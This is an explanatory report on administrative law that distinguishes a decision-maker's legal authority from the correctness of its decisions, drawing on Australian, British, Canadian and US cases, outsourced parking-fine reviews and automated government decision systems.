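# Legal Authority and Correctness in Government Decisions Made with AI

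## Two questions about any government decision

Administrative law governs how ministers, departments, councils and other public bodies use their powers over people, such as the powers to grant a visa, stop a payment or cancel a licence. A decision can fail because the decision-maker had no legal power to make it, or because the decision-maker had the power but got the answer wrong. Courts and tribunals treat these two failures differently, and the difference has come to matter more as governments use computers more widely. In 1994 the Department of Veterans' Affairs became the first in Australia to use an automated system for decisions. By 2023 Australian governments relied on such systems for hundreds of millions of decisions a year, according to the Federal Court judge Perry (2023) in *The Future of Administrative Discretions*.

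In this report, authority means legal power, from a statute or another source of law, to take a particular action about a particular person. Correctness means getting the facts, the calculation or the judgement right, whoever does it. Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make an administrative decision or to do part of the work. *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, applies the term to data matching and preliminary summaries as well as final decisions.

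### Where an official's power comes from

Officials need clear legal authority, usually from legislation, to make a decision that harms someone's interests, even if the decision seems sensible, according to the Queensland Ombudsman's *Good decisions resource*, a handbook from the independent office that investigates complaints about the state's public bodies. The legislation usually names who may act, such as a minister or a council. That person or body must act personally unless the law allows them to delegate the power, which means formally authorising someone else to use it.

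In Queensland, Parliament gives a power to a council, and the council passes a resolution delegating that specific power to its chief executive. The chief executive may delegate it to a suitably qualified employee or contractor, unless the council has ruled that out. Each delegation must be in writing and signed by the delegator. An employee who receives the power signs decisions in her own name, because she is using the power on her own behalf. If any step is missing, she does not have the power, however senior or expert she is.

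In *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, the New South Wales Ombudsman, Miller (2023), writes that a decision is properly authorised only if the legal power to make it exists, the person deciding holds that power, and the decision falls within its scope. Miller adds that only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a statutory corporation, can hold a statutory power, so software cannot. Some legislatures deal with this through a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer program's decision as the decision of a named official.

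Some powers leave no choice, such as when a surcharge must be added to a penalty that is paid late. Others carry a discretion, which is a choice about whether or how to act. The word "may" is the usual sign of a discretion. A broad standard such as "fit and proper person" is another, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman notes in *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Perry cites the High Court's description of discretion, in which no single consideration, and no combination of them, necessarily determines the result.

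An agency may write a policy to guide its staff in using a discretion, but it may not treat the discretion as a fixed rule. Doing so is unlawful and is called fettering. The Queensland Ombudsman lists flatly refusing to make exceptions as one symptom. A program that applies the same criteria to every case may therefore fetter discretion by design.

### Two kinds of review

In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful. It does not judge whether the decision was the best one available or substitute the one it would have preferred. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that, in England and Wales, a public body that loses a challenge may be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

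In merits review, a tribunal or official considers a decision afresh and can substitute a better one. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal reconsiders the facts, law and policy, considers new information, and can change the decision or make a new one. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which it replaced in October 2024, described the goal in *About the AAT* as the legally correct decision or, where more than one would be correct, the preferable one.

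Australia's Constitution guarantees a minimum of judicial review of federal officers' actions, which no statute can remove, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions* (2025). But the Tribunal can review a decision only where legislation provides for it. So a person can ask a court whether a federal official had the power to make a decision, but there may be no outside body that can reconsider whether the decision was right.

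The routes also do not match authority and correctness exactly. A tribunal looks at the law as well as the facts, and a court can intervene over an unfair hearing or an unreasonable result. New Zealand's government law office, Crown Law, describes a good decision as one that follows a fair process, complies with the law and is sound in substance. For most purposes fair process belongs with authority, because a court can set aside a decision made without it. Courts also distinguish between jurisdictional errors and errors within jurisdiction. A jurisdictional error breaches a limit or condition of the power, so the decision has no legal force. If the error is within jurisdiction, the decision stands until someone changes it on appeal or review.

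### Three kinds of system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. Three are enough for questions of authority.

A rules engine applies fixed instructions that people have written, such as reducing a payment by a set formula if income is above a certain amount. The same input gives the same output, and an expert can trace the steps, although thousands of interacting rules may be too many for anyone to hold in mind. Florida's benefits platform, ACCESS, is an example. Such platforms have typically failed because somebody coded a rule incorrectly. Writing legal rules in a form a computer can execute is called rules as code.

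A statistical model gets its rule from data. A program finds the weights that best predict the outcomes in records of past cases, then uses those weights to score new cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect its weights, but even experts cannot meaningfully inspect those of a large neural network.

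A language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It generates an answer piece by piece from the input an official or a program gives it, such as a case file and an instruction. An agent is usually a language model with access to tools. It can open a file, query a database or send a letter, then use the result to choose its next step. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which only answered questions, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agent that made the same mistake could also act on it.

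### Four combinations

Suppose that under an invented Act, a council may cancel a resident's parking permit if it reasonably believes that the holder has let someone else use it. The council may delegate this power only to its own employees, and has delegated it only to the permits manager. A private contractor handles the mail.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | The permits manager cancels the permit of a resident who has been renting it to a commuter. | The permits manager misreads a photograph and cancels the permit of a resident who never lent it to anyone. |
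| **No power** | The contractor's clerk cancels the permit of the resident who has been renting it to a commuter. | The contractor's clerk misreads the photograph and cancels the permit of the resident who never lent it to anyone. |

The manager's mistake over the photograph is an ordinary one. The cancellation stands until the resident asks for a review, someone looks again, and the permit is restored. The Victorian Ombudsman's *Melbourne Council agrees to refund parking fines which it had “unfairly” upheld* describes a roughly similar real case. The City of Melbourne had rejected appeals from drivers fined essentially for typing a zero instead of the letter O, or the reverse, and it agreed to refund the fines that it would withdraw under a new decision guide.

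Whether a factual mistake also leaves an official without authority can depend on the Act's wording. The invented Act requires only a reasonable belief, and the manager had one. If the council's power had depended on the resident *actually* lending the permit, the lending would have been a jurisdictional fact, meaning a fact or state of mind that must exist before anyone can use the power. The manager who misread the photograph would then have acted without authority as well.

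The cell where the clerk is right strikes people as strange. The resident broke the rule, and the clerk collected good evidence and reached the conclusion the manager would have reached. Anyone conducting a merits review would cancel the permit too. But nobody with the power to cancel it has done so, and in law the cancellation notice is only a letter from a mail room clerk. If the resident is fined the next morning for parking outside his house without a permit, he has a good argument that he still has one. To fix this, the manager has to read the file and make the decision herself. She can do that quickly, and the resident will probably lose his permit.

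Even a correct decision to cancel a permit must be made by someone with the authority to make it, just as a signature on a contract binds a company only if the signer had the authority to sign for it. This requirement can seem pedantic because in most of life, as when adding up a bill, a right answer doesn't depend on who gives it.

A case similar to the clerk's happened in Melbourne. Under Victoria's Infringements Act 2006, a motorist can ask the "enforcement agency" behind a parking fine to review it. Several councils outsourced those reviews to a private company, Tenix Solutions. In March 2019 two of them, Monash and Kingston, announced that they would refund more than 46,000 fines that Tenix had reviewed and upheld, at an estimated cost of A$4.9 million. The councils said they had learned that they should have made the final decisions themselves.

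Three other councils defended their arrangements, which the Victorian Ombudsman examined in *Investigation into three councils' outsourcing of parking fine internal reviews* (2020). At Glen Eira, the contractor, Tenix, decided the reviews itself. At Port Phillip and Stonnington, it sent most cases to council officers as recommendations. In 2016, a Port Phillip officer approved 107 recommendations one minute after the email containing them arrived. Stonnington's officers were slower, but took at most about three minutes per application. The Ombudsman concluded that Tenix had in effect made decisions at all three councils. The Ombudsman's staff had sampled only eight files at each council, but the contracts and emails supported the same conclusion.

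Stonnington noted in its reply that the share of fines upheld on review had stayed about the same after the council reduced Tenix's role. That is fairly weak evidence about correctness, since two processes can uphold the same share of fines but against different people, and it has no bearing on who held the power. Glen Eira recognised the distinction in its reply, noting that the Ombudsman had examined the contractor's legal authority and not the merit of any particular review.

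The legal conclusion is an ombudsman's opinion, not a court ruling. The Act's definition of an enforcement agency is hard to follow, and the councils had received conflicting advice. All three councils denied acting unlawfully but agreed to set up refund schemes. When a later report was published, the Ombudsman, Deborah Glass, said that people who do the wrong thing should be fined, but in accordance with legislation, as the Victorian Ombudsman's *More parking fines in doubt after Ombudsman follow-up report* records.

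Comparing Victoria with Queensland helps to distinguish authority from competence. A Queensland council's chief executive may delegate powers to a qualified contractor. Victoria's Local Government Act, as the Victorian Ombudsman read it, allowed delegation to council staff but not to private contractors. A contractor might therefore hold a delegated power in Cairns but not in Melbourne, despite having the same skills.

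### What testing measures

The council could replace the clerk with software. Before launch, its developers would run the program on a thousand old cases that the permits manager has already decided and count how often it gives her answer. If it did so 990 times, that would be a good result, but it would be the same whether or not the Act allowed software to cancel permits. The old files show how the manager decided each case, but not whether this program may make those decisions.

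The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore lists authority and testing as separate tasks. It says agencies should identify the legislative authority both for the decision and for automating it, and should test the system's rules. The tests are meant to show that decisions are legal as well as accurate. A good set of test cases will expose a formula that departs from the statute, but testing cannot provide legal authority if nobody signed the delegation.

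The two failures also affect different numbers of decisions. At 99 per cent accuracy, ten of the thousand residents get a wrong answer, and each can ask for a review. If the program had no authority, all thousand decisions are in doubt, including the 990 that were right. Monash and Kingston did not check their 46,000 fines for individual errors, because the doubt was about who had made the decisions. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme without a legal basis, affected far more people. Miller adds that a fault in an automated system may not be obvious to any one person it affects, and that the agency may struggle to find the source.

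How often the question of authority comes up depends on the system. A rules engine has a fixed list of possible outputs, so a lawyer can review the list before launch and again whenever the code or the law changes. A statistical model produces a score, and whatever someone then does with that score needs authority. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so approving the whole system does not settle whether it may send a particular letter to a particular resident. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents need monitoring and intervention while they run. They also report that no existing evaluation accurately captures how well agents handle administrative tasks, so even correctness is hard to measure for agents. One way to deal with authority for each action is an authority check, which tests whether the law permits the action before the action takes effect, regardless of how confident the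 model is.

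## Acting beyond power and making a mistake within it

To check a system's authority, a public body first has to know which mistakes take a decision outside the law and which only make it wrong. Three judges of the High Court of Australia defined the difference in *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018). Jurisdiction, they wrote, is the scope of the authority that a statute gives someone to make a decision with legal consequences. It includes the conditions that must exist before the decision-maker starts and those the decision-maker must meet along the way. Failing to meet one of these conditions is a jurisdictional error only if the failure is serious enough that the statute gives the decision no force. Such a decision is "no decision at all" for the purposes of the statute, even though it has been sent out and people may have acted on it.

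Lawyers sometimes say that an official who makes an error within jurisdiction has the authority to go wrong. Parliaments don't intend to authorise bad decisions, but a parliament that wants a question settled has to let somebody settle it, and that person will sometimes be mistaken. If every mistake made a decision invalid, nobody could rely on a permit or a pension until a court had confirmed it.

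In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), a case about a magistrate whom the state had not reappointed, Justice Brennan explained why judges do not correct such mistakes. Courts declare and enforce the legal limits of a power. The merits of a decision, "to the extent that they can be distinguished from legality", belong to the holder of the power, who answers for them politically and not to a judge. The qualification is needed because judges have never managed to separate merits from legality cleanly.

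One reason is that judges want lower bodies to obey the law, which in practice means the law as the judges understand it, but also want those bodies' decisions to have some finality, and these aims conflict. The High Court of Australia drew on this account, by the legal scholar Geoffrey Sawer, in *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010). The more a judge values obedience over finality, the more errors that judge will find to be jurisdictional. Sawer concluded that the question was "at bottom one of policy, not of logic".

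### Four cases that moved the line

Nineteenth-century English judges had a simple test for whether a magistrate had jurisdiction. In 1841 Lord Denman held that jurisdiction depends on the nature of the charge, not on whether it is true, so a court can decide whether the magistrate has it before the hearing begins. A magistrate with power to try thefts could therefore convict the wrong man of theft and stay within his jurisdiction. But the test does not cover failures that happen later, such as when a magistrate begins a case properly and then refuses to hear the accused.

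The House of Lords broke with that test in *Anisminic Ltd v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968). Anisminic was a British company that had mined manganese in Sinai. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Egyptian government seized its property, which the company valued at over £4 million, and later sold it to an Egyptian organisation called T.E.D.O. Anisminic then agreed to sell T.E.D.O. its whole Egyptian business for £500,000. In 1959 Egypt paid Britain £27.5 million to settle claims like this one, and the Foreign Compensation Commission was responsible for deciding who qualified.

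The rules required the Commission to check that the owner of the property, and any "successor in title", had been British. The Commission decided that T.E.D.O. was Anisminic's successor and rejected the claim because T.E.D.O. was not British. Anisminic went to court, although the Act barred courts from questioning the Commission's determinations.

The Law Lords found for the company by three to two. Lord Reid read the rules to mean that an original owner who was still there to make a claim did not have to prove anything about successors. The Commission had therefore rejected the claim on a ground it had no right to consider, so its decision was a nullity. The clause keeping the courts out did not protect the decision, because the clause covered determinations and this decision only looked like one. Lord Reid compared it to a forged order, reasoning that Parliament surely did not mean to stop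 a court from finding out that an order was forged.

Lord Reid thought that only some mistakes had this effect. If the rules had allowed the Commission to ask about successors, its finding that T.E.D.O. was one would have stood, right or wrong. The errors he thought would nullify a decision included acting in bad faith, holding an unfair hearing, answering a question that nobody had referred to the body, and ignoring something it had to consider.

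Lord Morris accepted nearly all of this, including that a court could check whether the Commission had acted within its authority but not whether it was right. He dissented because he thought that working out what the rules meant was part of the Commission's job. The two judges therefore disagreed about whether misreading the rules took the Commission outside its authority or was a mistake within it. Much of the later trouble comes from that disagreement.

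Australia's High Court addressed this distinction in *Craig v South Australia* (1995). Survive Law's *Craig v South Australia (1995) 184 CLR 163* recounts that Anthony Craig faced charges including car theft and arson, and had no lawyer. The trial judge found that this was not Craig's fault and halted the case until he could get a lawyer. The state's Supreme Court quashed the judge's order, but the High Court restored it because any mistake the judge had made was within his jurisdiction.

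The High Court then explained that a stricter rule applies to administrative bodies. An ordinary trial court usually has the authority to decide questions of law, so it can overlook a relevant matter without losing its jurisdiction. An administrative tribunal normally has no authority to settle the law conclusively. If an error of law leads it to ask the wrong question, ignore relevant material or rely on irrelevant material, and this affects how it uses its power, it has exceeded that power. Government agencies fall under this stricter rule whether or not their officials use computers.

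In 2001 the Australian Parliament tried to keep most immigration decisions out of court by adding to the Migration Act a clause barring review and a 35-day time limit for applications. An asylum seeker challenged both in the High Court of Australia in *Plaintiff S157/2002 v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2003). The judges left the clause in place but read it as protecting only decisions free of jurisdictional error, much as Lord Reid had read the clause in *Anisminic*.

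This time they could rely on a constitution. Section 75(v) guarantees a minimum of judicial review by letting people ask the High Court for orders against federal officers. Parliament also cannot let an administrative body conclusively decide the limits of its own power. After this case, the distinction in Australia between acting beyond power and making a mistake within it now marked the part of judicial review that the federal Parliament could not abolish.

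*Kirk* did the same for the states. In March 2001 the manager of a New South Wales farm died after he left a formed road on an all-terrain vehicle (Finn, 2010). The state's workplace safety authority prosecuted the company that owned the farm and the company's director, Mr Kirk. The charges never identified what either should have done differently. The state's Industrial Court convicted them anyway, treating the duty to keep workers safe as something close to a guarantee. The prosecution had also called Mr Kirk as its own witness. Both sides had agreed to this, but the rules of evidence forbid it even when the accused consents.

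A state law made the Industrial Court's decisions final, but the High Court of Australia still quashed the convictions. The Industrial Court could convict people only of an identified offence and only after a trial under the rules of evidence, and neither condition was met. The High Court held that no state parliament could stop its Supreme Court from correcting errors of this kind, because that would create "islands of power immune from supervision and restraint". A state could still prevent review of errors made within jurisdiction.

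Finn notes that after *Kirk*, the availability of review in every Australian jurisdiction would depend on whether a decision involved jurisdictional error. Yet the judges in *Kirk* said that it was "neither necessary, nor possible" to define the full limits of jurisdictional error, and that the examples in *Craig* were not exhaustive.

### The recognised kinds of jurisdictional error

Judges have instead built up a list of jurisdictional errors. *Jurisdictional error* (Wright and Cunningham-Foran, 2024) summarises the High Court's recent version, which the judges expressly left open to additions. The table below applies the main entries from that version and the earlier cases to the invented parking Act, which requires the permits manager to reasonably believe that the holder lent the permit.

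| Kind of error | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | Outer limit of the power | A contractor's clerk cancels the permit. |
| Wrong subject | Outer limit of the power | The manager uses the parking Act to cancel a resident's street-trading licence. |
| Missing jurisdictional fact | Outer limit of the power | The manager cancels the permit without forming any belief about whether the resident lent it. |
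| Unfair procedure or bias | Procedure | The manager gives the resident no chance to answer the allegation. |
| Wrong question | Reasoning | The manager asks whether the resident still needs the permit. |
| Relevant matter ignored, or irrelevant matter relied on | Reasoning | The manager counts the resident's complaints about the council against him. |
| Unreasonableness | Reasoning | The manager infers that the resident lent the permit from a photograph of an empty parking space. |

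The manager who merely misreads a photograph does none of these things.

The middle column sorts the errors by a practical distinction rather than a legal one, since an Australian court can set a decision aside for any error in the table. But errors in different rows need different kinds of checks. An auditor who has the Act, the delegation and the file can usually tell whether the right person decided about the right subject without judging that person's reasoning. The auditor has to reconstruct the decision-maker's thinking to find out whether she asked the wrong question.

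Misreading a statute is hard to classify because it can fall into several rows. An official who misunderstands her Act may answer the wrong question, and so may make an order of a kind that the Act does not allow. The judges in *Kirk* described the Industrial Court's mistake in both ways. The court in *Craig* had already acknowledged that the line is "particularly difficult to discern" when a body has misconstrued its own statute. *Teaching Anisminic in a Foreign Language*, a post by the legal scholar Paul Daly on Administrative Law Matters, suggests that *Anisminic* matters more for its list of nullifying errors than for any fine distinction about jurisdiction. That seems right for someone trying to avoid the errors.

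### Facts that must exist first

Some statutes make the power depend on the fact itself, as the parking Act would if it required that the resident had actually lent the permit. In the High Court of Australia's *City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000), the law prohibited consent to a "non-complying" development, and the parties disputed whether a proposed waste plant was one. The judges treated the classification as a jurisdictional fact, so a court had to decide it for itself, however careful and honest the planning authority's opinion was. If a planning authority gets such a fact wrong, it has no power to consent.

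More often the condition is a state of mind, such as when the official must be "satisfied" of something or "reasonably believe" it. A court then asks whether the official actually reached that state of mind, reasonably and on a correct understanding of the law, rather than whether the belief was true.

The High Court of Australia's *Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v Minister for Territory Families and Urban Housing* (2026) shows how easily officials can miss a condition of this kind. In November 2021 a Northern Territory minister, acting as another minister's delegate, granted an agricultural company a 30-year licence to pump groundwater at Singleton Station, enough each year to fill 16,000 Olympic swimming pools. The Water Act capped licences at ten years unless the decision-maker was satisfied that special circumstances justified a longer period.

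An amendment about seven weeks earlier had given that judgement to whoever decided on the licence. Until then it had been the Minister's to make, and the environment minister had made it in February. Nobody told the deciding minister about the change. Her briefings did not mention the condition, and the extracts from the Act in her papers left out the section that contained it.

There may have been good reasons for a long licence. A review panel had advised that more than ten years was "appropriate for a large-scale development such as that proposed", and the minister accepted the panel's views. The Territory's Court of Appeal inferred that she must have been satisfied that special circumstances existed. The High Court disagreed and quashed the licence. The panel had not asked whether there were special circumstances, and in any case the minister had to consider the question herself. Chief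 Justice Gageler concluded that everyone had overlooked the limit.

The corporation representing the native title holders also argued that the minister had not properly considered Aboriginal cultural values. Here it lost. The Act required her to take those values into account, and she had done so, but how closely she examined them and how much weight she gave them were for her to decide. So in a single decision the same minister had a good deal of room for judgement about cultural values and no power at all to grant a term of 30 years, because she had not asked herself one question. (The corporation did win on fairness. The licence allowed the company to arrange the assessment of its own effects on cultural values, and nobody had given the native title holders a chance to object to that.)

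### Errors that could not have changed the outcome

Australian law also requires materiality, which means that breaking a condition ordinarily makes a decision invalid only if the breach could realistically have changed the outcome.

The leading case is *Hossain*. Sorwar Hossain, a citizen of Bangladesh, applied for a partner visa in 2015. He had to apply within 28 days of his last visa expiring, unless there were compelling reasons to waive the rule, and that visa had expired almost ten years earlier. He also had to have no debts to the government, or a suitable arrangement to pay them. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal found against him on both points. It made an error of law on the time limit because it considered whether compelling reasons existed when he applied, rather than when it made its decision. It made no error on the debt, since Hossain admitted that he owed money and the Tribunal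 did not believe that he meant to pay it.

The High Court held that the error was not jurisdictional, because the Tribunal had to refuse the visa while the debt was unpaid, whatever it thought about the time limit. Hossain paid the debt about three months after the Tribunal's decision, before his case reached a court. The payment did not help him, because the court had to assess the decision as it stood when the Tribunal made it.

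The judges disagreed for several years about how to apply the test, and were at times "squarely at odds", according to Daly's post *New Material* on Administrative Law Matters. They agreed on a single set of guidance in the High Court of Australia's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024). The case concerned a Vietnamese man who had arrived in 1997 and lost his visa after a series of prison sentences. In deciding whether to restore the visa, the Tribunal had to weigh considerations from a ministerial direction, and it misapplied some of them. A lower court thought this had made no difference.

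The High Court found it enough that the decision "could realistically have been different". The man did not have to prove that he would have won, and the judges refused to redo the Tribunal's weighing to guess the result. Wright and Cunningham-Foran stress that the threshold is low, since "realistically" rules out only fanciful or improbable outcomes. Once a person meets it, a court will normally set the decision aside unless the result would inevitably have been the same.

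Comparing the two cases suggests that whether an error is material depends on whether the decision-maker applies fixed criteria or weighs considerations. An error on one of several separate visa tests may be harmless because the applicant failed another. When an official weighs many considerations together, an error about any of them may have changed the result. The same probably holds for automated systems. An agency can show that a rules engine would have refused a claim under a different rule. If a language model has read a whole file and produced an overall assessment, the agency will find it harder to show that the result would have been the same without the error.

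Raad, in *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection*, objects that the materiality test makes jurisdiction depend on the facts of the particular case, and so strains the separation between legality and merits. The objection has some force, because the judges in *Hossain* had to look at whether a man had paid his debts to find out whether the Tribunal had exceeded its power. But asking whether a decision could have been different is not the same as asking whether it was right. In *LPDT*, the judges sent the case back for the Tribunal to decide again, without saying that the man deserved his visa.

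Some errors invalidate a decision whether or not they affected the outcome. Bias is the clearest example. Justice Nettle gave another in *Hossain*, where an official has to apply a single criterion and applies the wrong one. Chief Justice Gageler took a similar view of the missing state of mind in *Mpwerempwer* and saw no need for a separate inquiry into materiality. By the same reasoning, if the contractor's clerk cancels a parking permit, the cancellation should be invalid even if the permits manager would have cancelled it too.

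### The argument that there is no line

Many judges and scholars think that the whole distinction is a mistake. Their case, put together from several courts, runs roughly as follows.

1. A public body has only the powers that the law gives it.
2. The law gives those powers on the understanding that the body will apply the law correctly. No parliament authorises a body to misread its own Act.
3. So a body that misreads its Act does something that the law has not authorised.
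4. People can describe almost any legal requirement either as a limit on a power or as a rule about how to use it. "The council may cancel permits, and must check that the holder lent them" is hard to tell apart from "the council may cancel only permits that the holder lent".
5. Nothing in the law decides which description is the right one. Judges choose the word "jurisdictional" when they already think that they ought to step in.

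If this is right, judges use the word to state a conclusion, and it cannot be a reason for that conclusion. Justice Kirby of the High Court of Australia said much the same in 2008, in a passage that the law firm Armstrong Legal reproduces. He called the classification "conclusory" and thought most people would regard it as "a lawyer's fancy".

English judges accepted the first three steps of the argument. In the decades after *Anisminic*, they came to hold that any error of law by an administrative body puts its decision outside its powers. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Hull University Visitor, ex parte Page* (1993). *Kirk* cites *Page* as a step that Australia has not taken. But *Page* also made an exception for university visitors, officials who rule on a university's internal law. Courts do not correct a visitor's errors about that law.

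Parliament has also kept trying to bring the distinction back. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court considered a clause that shielded decisions of the tribunal for complaints about the intelligence services, including decisions "as to whether they have jurisdiction". The judges held, by four to three, that courts could still correct the tribunal's errors of law. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 used more careful wording to protect certain decisions of the Upper Tribunal. Its exceptions are close to the line that the judges had given up. A court may still step in if the tribunal had no valid application before it, if its membership was improper, if it acted in bad faith, or if it fundamentally breached natural justice.

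The US Supreme Court accepted the fourth step but drew a very different conclusion. A federal law requires local authorities to rule on applications for mobile phone masts within a reasonable time. The Federal Communications Commission, the national telecoms regulator, decided that this normally meant 90 or 150 days, depending on the type of application. Two Texas cities objected that the regulator had no authority to interpret that part of the law.

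When *City of Arlington v FCC* was decided in 2013, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Australian judges in *City of Enfield* had declined to adopt it. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the doctrine applied even when the ambiguity concerned the limits of the agency's own power. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that it did. He reasoned that the idea of jurisdiction makes sense for courts because a court can decide a case wrongly and still bind the parties. But Congress prescribes both what an agency may do and how it must do it, so an agency that breaks either kind of rule has exceeded its power. For agencies, he wrote, the distinction between jurisdictional and other questions "is a mirage". Chief Justice Roberts dissented, saying that a court should not defer to an agency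 until the court itself has decided that Congress gave the agency the power to interpret the provision.

Canada's Supreme Court reached the same position in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, the Toronto-born son of Russian spies. The Court held that the official's reading of the citizenship law was unreasonable. It also said it would stop treating questions of jurisdiction as a separate class on which judges must find the correct answer for themselves. It reasoned that almost any complaint about a decision can be framed as a claim that the official lacked authority. Canadian courts now usually ask whether a body's reading of its own statute was reasonable. They still require the correct answer to a few kinds of question, such as which of two administrative bodies has authority over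 a matter.

These courts all gave up much the same distinction between acting beyond power and making a mistake within it, but they then took very different approaches to legal questions. English judges correct nearly every error of law. American judges, as of 2013, deferred to agencies on every ambiguity, and Canadian judges usually check for reasonableness. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that courts should treat questions about power like other legal questions, not how they should treat either.

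In *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, including when an agency's power is at stake, so the issue that divided Scalia and Roberts has mostly gone away. But the Court added that Congress may give an agency discretion. When it does, judges determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. This is fairly close to what Brennan wrote in *Quin*.

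The second step of the argument against the line is too strong. Parliaments sometimes let a body give the final answer to a legal question, even if that answer is wrong. University visitors are an example, and on Lord Morris's reading so was the Foreign Compensation Commission. The fourth step is true of many requirements but not all. It is hard to describe a mail room clerk, to whom nobody has delegated anything, as having used the council's power badly. The argument also mainly concerns errors of law, so it gives no reason to think that a manager who misreads a photograph has exceeded her powers.

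The High Court of Australia said in an earlier case, and repeated in *Kirk*, that the difficulty of drawing a bright line between acting beyond power and making a mistake within it should not hide the difference between clear cases of each.

### What survives the dispute

The main defence of the distinction in Australia is that the constitution requires one. Parliaments can restrict judicial review of some errors but not others, so judges need a way to tell them apart. According to *Hossain*, courts cannot avoid the distinction as long as they have to fall back on the minimum of review that the constitution guarantees. McDonald (2019) nevertheless thinks that Australian lawyers should resist the concept, though he accepts that the High Court is unlikely to drop it soon.

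The constitutional reply shows that Australia needs a line between acting beyond power and making a mistake within it. It does not show where that line runs, or that judges find it by logic. The judges in *Hossain* more or less admit this. They adopt the view of the American scholar Louis Jaffe that "jurisdiction" is a word for how grave an error is. They add that if Parliament had provided for judicial review more fully by statute, Australian lawyers might have stopped using the word for administrative decisions.

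All sides in this dispute accept the first step of the argument, that a public body has only the powers the law gives it. Scalia relied on it to deny that jurisdiction was special. English judges relied on it to strike down decisions for any error of law, and the Canadian judges who abandoned jurisdictional questions still insisted that officials must stay within their statutes. The dispute is over how many errors count as exceeding a power and whether a judge or an agency should have the final say on what the power covers.

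### What a system designer can rely on

A designer can therefore build on the idea of limited power without taking a side. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States all treat three things as matters of legal power: who may act, on what subject, and which facts or findings must come first, though the consequences of getting them wrong vary. A public body can usually write these requirements down before a system handles its first case.

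It has to take them from the wording of the statute, which a lawyer should read. For example, the Act may require the permits manager to hold a reasonable belief that the resident lent the permit. If software calculates a 98 per cent chance that the resident did, that result is evidence for the belief, but the manager still has to form it.

In *Mpwerempwer*, the minister's staff appear to have worked from an outdated understanding of an Act that had changed seven weeks earlier. A system that stores outdated conditions would repeat the same oversight in every case, so each condition needs a record of the version of the law it came from.

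A decision that stays inside the outer limits may still be invalid in Australia if the official or the program addressed the wrong question or ignored something relevant. Passing a check on those limits therefore does not prove that the decision is lawful, although failing it is a good reason to stop. Designers also should not treat materiality as a margin of error, because judges apply that test afterwards, to one decision, with the evidence in front of them. An agency that knows its system skips a required step cannot sensibly plan on the step turning out not to have mattered.

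## Why being right does not by itself give authority

If a designer stops a system because it lacks authority, a colleague who has seen the error rates may object that, if the system gets more cases right than officials do, stopping it hurts people for the sake of a formality. Lawyers reply that a public body has only the powers the law gives it, but the colleague is objecting to that very rule. Judges rarely have to defend the rule because they take for granted some version of the division between legality and merits that Justice Brennan drew in *Quin*. Political philosophers have tried to defend it with an argument that needs only two premises.

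1. Nobody may use coercive public power over people without a justification that those people could reasonably accept.
2. Being better than others at finding the right answer is not such a justification.
3. So a more accurate decision-maker gains no power over people by being more accurate.

This argument concerns authority in the moral sense, which Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Legal authority is different, since an unjust regime can validly appoint a tax collector. But in a democracy, the public grants and limits power mainly through statutes. If accuracy alone gave someone the moral right to decide, it would be odd for a statute to require anything else.

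### The expert and the boss

Estlund, a political philosopher, argues against what he calls epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this settles who should be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so it needs some other justification, and expertise is a tempting one.

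Estlund thinks knowledge does not by itself give authority, because people disagree about who the experts are. Suppose that one religion is true and its clergy know what God wants. If knowledge gave authority, the clergy could rule over atheists, who do not recognize that the clergy know this. Estlund therefore requires any justification of authority to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Even a mistaken view can be qualified on his account. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, because otherwise a bigot's objection could defeat the justification for a government.

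Accuracy still matters in this theory. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin flips. He prefers the model of a jury trial. A guilty verdict obliges the jailer to keep the prisoner locked up, within limits, even if the jury got it wrong. A random verdict would not create this obligation, which depends partly on trials being fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent. So the procedure has to be reasonably accurate, but a jailer with better judgement than the jury still has no authority to release prisoners.

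The economist Bryan Caplan debated this with Estlund on Cato Unbound, an online forum. In *The Bossy Majority* (2006), Caplan wrote that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is more arrogant to do it when you don't. Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too, but said that his question about what makes someone boss sometimes has a good answer. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that a test of general acceptability comes very close to assuming that democracy is right. This worry has some force, because so much depends on which views count as qualified. Viehoff notes in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that other critics doubt there is a principled way to decide which do.

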